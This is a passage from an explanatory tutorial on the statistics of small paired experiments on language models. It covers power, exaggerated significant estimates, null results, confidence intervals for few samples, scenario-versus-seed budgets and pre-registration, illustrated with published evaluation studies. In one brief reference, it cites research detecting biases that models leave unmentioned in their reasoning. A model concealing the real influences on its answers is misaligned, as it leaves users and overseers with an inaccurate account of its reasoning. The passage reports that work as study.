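With separate draws, only about 1 in 260 significant results in this example has the wrong sign, but wrong signs become common when the effect is small. If rejection raises stopping only from 0.30 to 0.35, about 1.3% of experiments with 12 pairs and separate draws will be significant. In nearly a fifth of those, rejection will appear to make the model *less* likely to stop, and in all of them the estimated effect will be at least ten times too large. For a one-token answer, a shared draw with a stable sampler rules out wrong signs, but then only about one experiment in 100,000 would be significant.

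An exaggerated estimate can also make the next experiment too small. An experimenter who believed an estimate of 50 points and could share the random draw within each pair would calculate that 15 pairs give 80% power. If the true effect is 20 points, 15 pairs give 6% power.

Using more pairs mostly fixes the problem. With 60 pairs, the average significant estimate is about 27 points with separate draws and almost exactly 20 with a shared draw.

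Choosing the largest of several estimates has a similar effect. Mao and colleagues highlight a partly trained model whose accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points across eight seeds when they rewarded its answers at random. Four of the seeds accounted for most of that gain. The average was also the highest of 12 from different stages of the model's training, the lowest of which was −11.8 points. Mao and colleagues report all of this, but the 26.8 would still probably shrink if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds.

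### Null results

If none of 10 pairs is discordant, it is tempting to conclude that the message makes no difference. But if a share *r* of all possible pairs is discordant, the chance of seeing none in 10 is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. This stays above 5% until *r* reaches 26%, so the message could still be changing the answer in a quarter of pairs. For *n* pairs, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The average effect cannot be larger than the share of discordant pairs, so the same limit applies to it.

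Sethi used this formula for a small model that moved around a simulated house by typing commands. In 90 episodes, the checking software used more than four times as many calls to the model and left every success and failure unchanged. If the episodes had been independent, the limit would have been 3.3 percentage points, but they covered only 26 different set-ups, so Sethi reports a limit of 10.9 points.

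A null result is also uninformative if the treatment never happened. In a larger study with the arithmetic problems, three versions of Sethi's checking software did not replace any of the 60 answers, so the study could not show whether replacing answers helps. One answer improved, but on that problem the model also gave different answers to identical requests at temperature 0. In the invented experiment, the model might overlook the reviewer's message in a long session. The experimenter can check by asking the model, in a separate branch, what the reviewer decided.

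Many null results come from effects too small for the experiment to detect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) studies how a model's stored memories change when another model uses them. Adding a disambiguation step changed a drift score by 0.009 over 172 paired comparisons, but the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.033 or more. The paper concludes that the result fits a small effect at least as well as no effect, and that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as many comparisons.

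This calculation is most useful when done before the experiment, using the smallest effect that would matter. Putting the observed effect into a power formula afterwards adds nothing because, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) notes, comparing an already tested effect with the smallest detectable one only restates the *p*-value. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore uses the observed gap only to estimate how many prompts a benchmark would need to detect a gap of that size, not to judge whether a ranking is true.

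An experimenter who wants to claim that rejection makes no important difference must first decide how large a difference would be important, for example 10 points. The usual equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −10 and 10 points. Suppose the model asks to stop 30% of the time after either message. With separate draws, 60 pairs give an interval of about 14 points on either side of the estimate, so the test would fail even though the claim is true. With 300 pairs, the interval extends about 6 points each way, and the test would usually succeed. A working shared draw makes this much easier, because 60 pairs with none discordant limit the effect to 5 points.

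### Intervals for small samples

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula extends the interval about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent measurements roughly follows a bell curve. Miller's 2024 proposal for putting error bars on language-model evaluations also relies on this theorem.

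Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem are unsuitable for fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, as though there were no uncertainty, and the same would happen with 12 pairs if none were discordant.

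Bowyer and his co-authors recommend the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, or a simple Bayesian interval. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a description of which values are plausible before the experiment, and updates it with the data. The choice of method matters a great deal for the seven discordant pairs in the invented data, of which six show more stopping after a rejection:

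| Method | 95% interval for the share showing more stopping |
|---|---|
| Two standard errors | 60% to 112% |
| Wilson | 49% to 97% |
| Bayesian, all shares equally plausible beforehand | 47% to 97% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 42% to 99.6% |

The interval from the usual formula excludes an even split (50%) and includes impossible values above 100%. The other three intervals include 50%, in agreement with the sign test. Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval wider than necessary, though its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level.

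The Bayesian analysis gives a 96% probability that more than half of all discordant pairs show more stopping after a rejection. With so little data, the prior has a large effect on this figure. An experimenter who began by expecting a fairly even split, as if they had already seen ten discordant pairs divided 5 to 5, would get 89%. A report should therefore state the prior and show the result under at least one other.

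The confidence interval should also account for the pairing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning, testing 30 to 190 possible biases for each model. It detected 52 biases, with an average size of 3.4 points, but only 35 had confidence intervals that excluded zero. One likely reason is that the paper's power calculation uses McNemar's paired test, while its intervals come from a method designed for two independent groups.

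### More scenarios or more seeds

With a budget of 100 pairs, the experimenter can run a few scenarios with many seeds each or many scenarios with a few seeds each. If there are *S* scenarios with *m* seeds each, the variance of the average effect is

variance between scenarios / *S* + variance within a scenario / (*S* × *m*)

Say the effect has a variance of 0.04 between scenarios, and the differences within a scenario have a variance of 0.16:

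| Scenarios | Seeds in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.045 |

Using 20 scenarios instead of 4 nearly halves the standard error with the same number of sessions. It also makes a significant result possible when each scenario counts as one observation, since four scenarios can't give a *p*-value below 0.125 even if rejection increases stopping in all of them.

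Qiu (2026) measured this effect with real answers in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark has many versions of each arithmetic problem, made by changing details such as the names and numbers in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a small Qwen model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 with ten problems from each of 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals don't account for this difference, and in the second design they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

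Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, but the method breaks down when there are very few groups. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark that Bjarnason and his co-authors used, the figure was 53% for 40 tasks from two code repositories and zero for 40 tasks from one, since a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates that variation from earlier results. Estimates from ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench were within 3% of the typical increase in standard deviation for designs with two or more repositories.

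The penalty depends on how much the groups differ. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the arithmetic results, while repositories accounted for only about 3% in the software results. Concentrating 40 tasks in two repositories therefore raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. These figures describe variation in scores, but what matters for matched pairs is how much the *effect* varies between scenarios, which the experimenter has to measure in a pilot.

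*Code-Anchored Review Feedback* ran 36 programming tasks 13 times for each model and measured how much grouping by task increased the variance of paired differences. Depending on the model and the outcome, the variance was 2.4 to 12.4 times as large as for independent pairs. In the worst case, 468 pairs gave about as much information as 38 independent pairs, hardly more than one per task. A change of wording appeared to improve one model's results by 27.6 points, but the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points for that model. In the paper's words, an effect of that size "can neither be shown nor ruled out".

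Extra seeds are more useful when most of the noise comes from sampling within a scenario. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which collecting more responses to each question reduced the smallest detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Scenarios also take time to write. If a new scenario costs as much as *C* extra pairs, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to use

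*m* = √(*C* × variance within / variance between)

seeds in each. With the variances above and a scenario that costs as much as 25 pairs, this gives 10 seeds per scenario. If new scenarios are free, one seed in each is most precise, but at least some scenarios need two or more seeds to show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

### Twenty-eight models and a coin game

A study's sample can look much larger than it is. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average prize is infinite, but people usually offer only a small sum. Most of the models did the same. At temperature 0.7, 26 of the 28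 gave a finite amount, and the median bid was $10.

The 28 units here are models. Each answered every prompt 30 times at temperature 0.7 and 10 times at temperature 0, and the researchers kept the median. Repeating the prompts makes each model's bid more stable but doesn't add any models. The 28 models are also not a random sample, since nine are versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

The researchers also added the words "Imagine you are a human" and compared each model's bids with and without them, in the original game and four variants. At temperature 0, the bid fell in 32 of the 140 comparisons, rose in 22 and stayed the same in 86. A sign test on the 54 changes gives a *p*-value of 0.22. Even this overstates the evidence for an effect, because the test treats five bids from the same model as independent.

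The difference is greater in their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Bids fell in 25 of 48 comparisons and rose in 5. If the comparisons were independent, the *p*-value would be 0.0003. But all 48 come from three pairs of Qwen models, and three pairs can't give a *p*-value below 0.25. The counts are good evidence that those three models bid less after tuning on these prompts, but weak evidence about what instruction tuning does to models in general.

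### Claims for 5, 12, 60 and 300 pairs

The following table assumes that the pairs are independent for the claim in question, and that the model asks to stop 30% of the time after an acceptance:

| Pairs | Effect with 80% power, shared draw | Effect with 80% power, separate draws | Upper limit on discordant pairs if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none | 45% |
| 12 | 58 points | 62 points | 22% |
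| 60 | 13 points | 28 points | 5% |
| 300 | 3 points | 11 points | 1% |

Five pairs can show that the software works, that the model responds to the message and that a repeated session gives the same answer. If the computation is exact, a single pair can also support a claim about one session. Five pairs can't establish an average effect with the sign test.

Twelve pairs can detect an effect only if rejection almost reverses the model's behaviour. They are more useful as a pilot, though the estimates are still rough. If 3 of the 12 pairs are discordant, the true share of discordant pairs could be anywhere from 5% to 57%, and the number of pairs needed for the main experiment is just as uncertain. The experimenter should report the counts and the interval, and make no claim that rejection does or doesn't matter.

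Sixty pairs can establish a 20-point effect if the shared random draw still keeps the paired outcomes correlated at the last answer. If it doesn't, the chance of detecting the effect is about even. Twenty source texts with three seeds each would support a cautious claim about similar texts, provided that the effect doesn't vary much from text to text.

With 300 pairs, the experimenter can detect an effect of about 11 points without any shared randomness, so this number suits long answers or a provider that ignores seeds. It also allows several wordings and both question orders. But with 150 pairs in each order and separate draws, the effects in the two orders would have to differ by about 22 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

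All these figures apply only if the experimenter chose the test and the number of pairs before seeing the results. Even reasonable choices made afterwards can change a conclusion. In one of Sethi's data sets, keeping the 30 answers on which a model's samples agreed most gave an accuracy of 100%. But the cut-off fell among eight answers tied for agreement, and ordering those eight differently could have lowered the accuracy to 96.7%.

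Stopping early is a more serious problem. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models can read price charts, warns that stopping after an interim look at the data invalidates a test designed for a fixed number of observations. Suppose the message has no effect and the experimenter plans to collect 20 discordant pairs. A single sign test at the end gives a false alarm 4% of the time. If the experimenter repeats the test after every discordant pair and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to 11%.

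Before the first session, the experimenter should write down the main question, how to score unclear answers, which sessions to exclude, what counts as one observation, which statistical test to use and how many pairs to run. If sessions are expensive, the plan can specify a sequential test, which allows the experimenter to check the results early and stop. It sets a stricter threshold for each check so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%.
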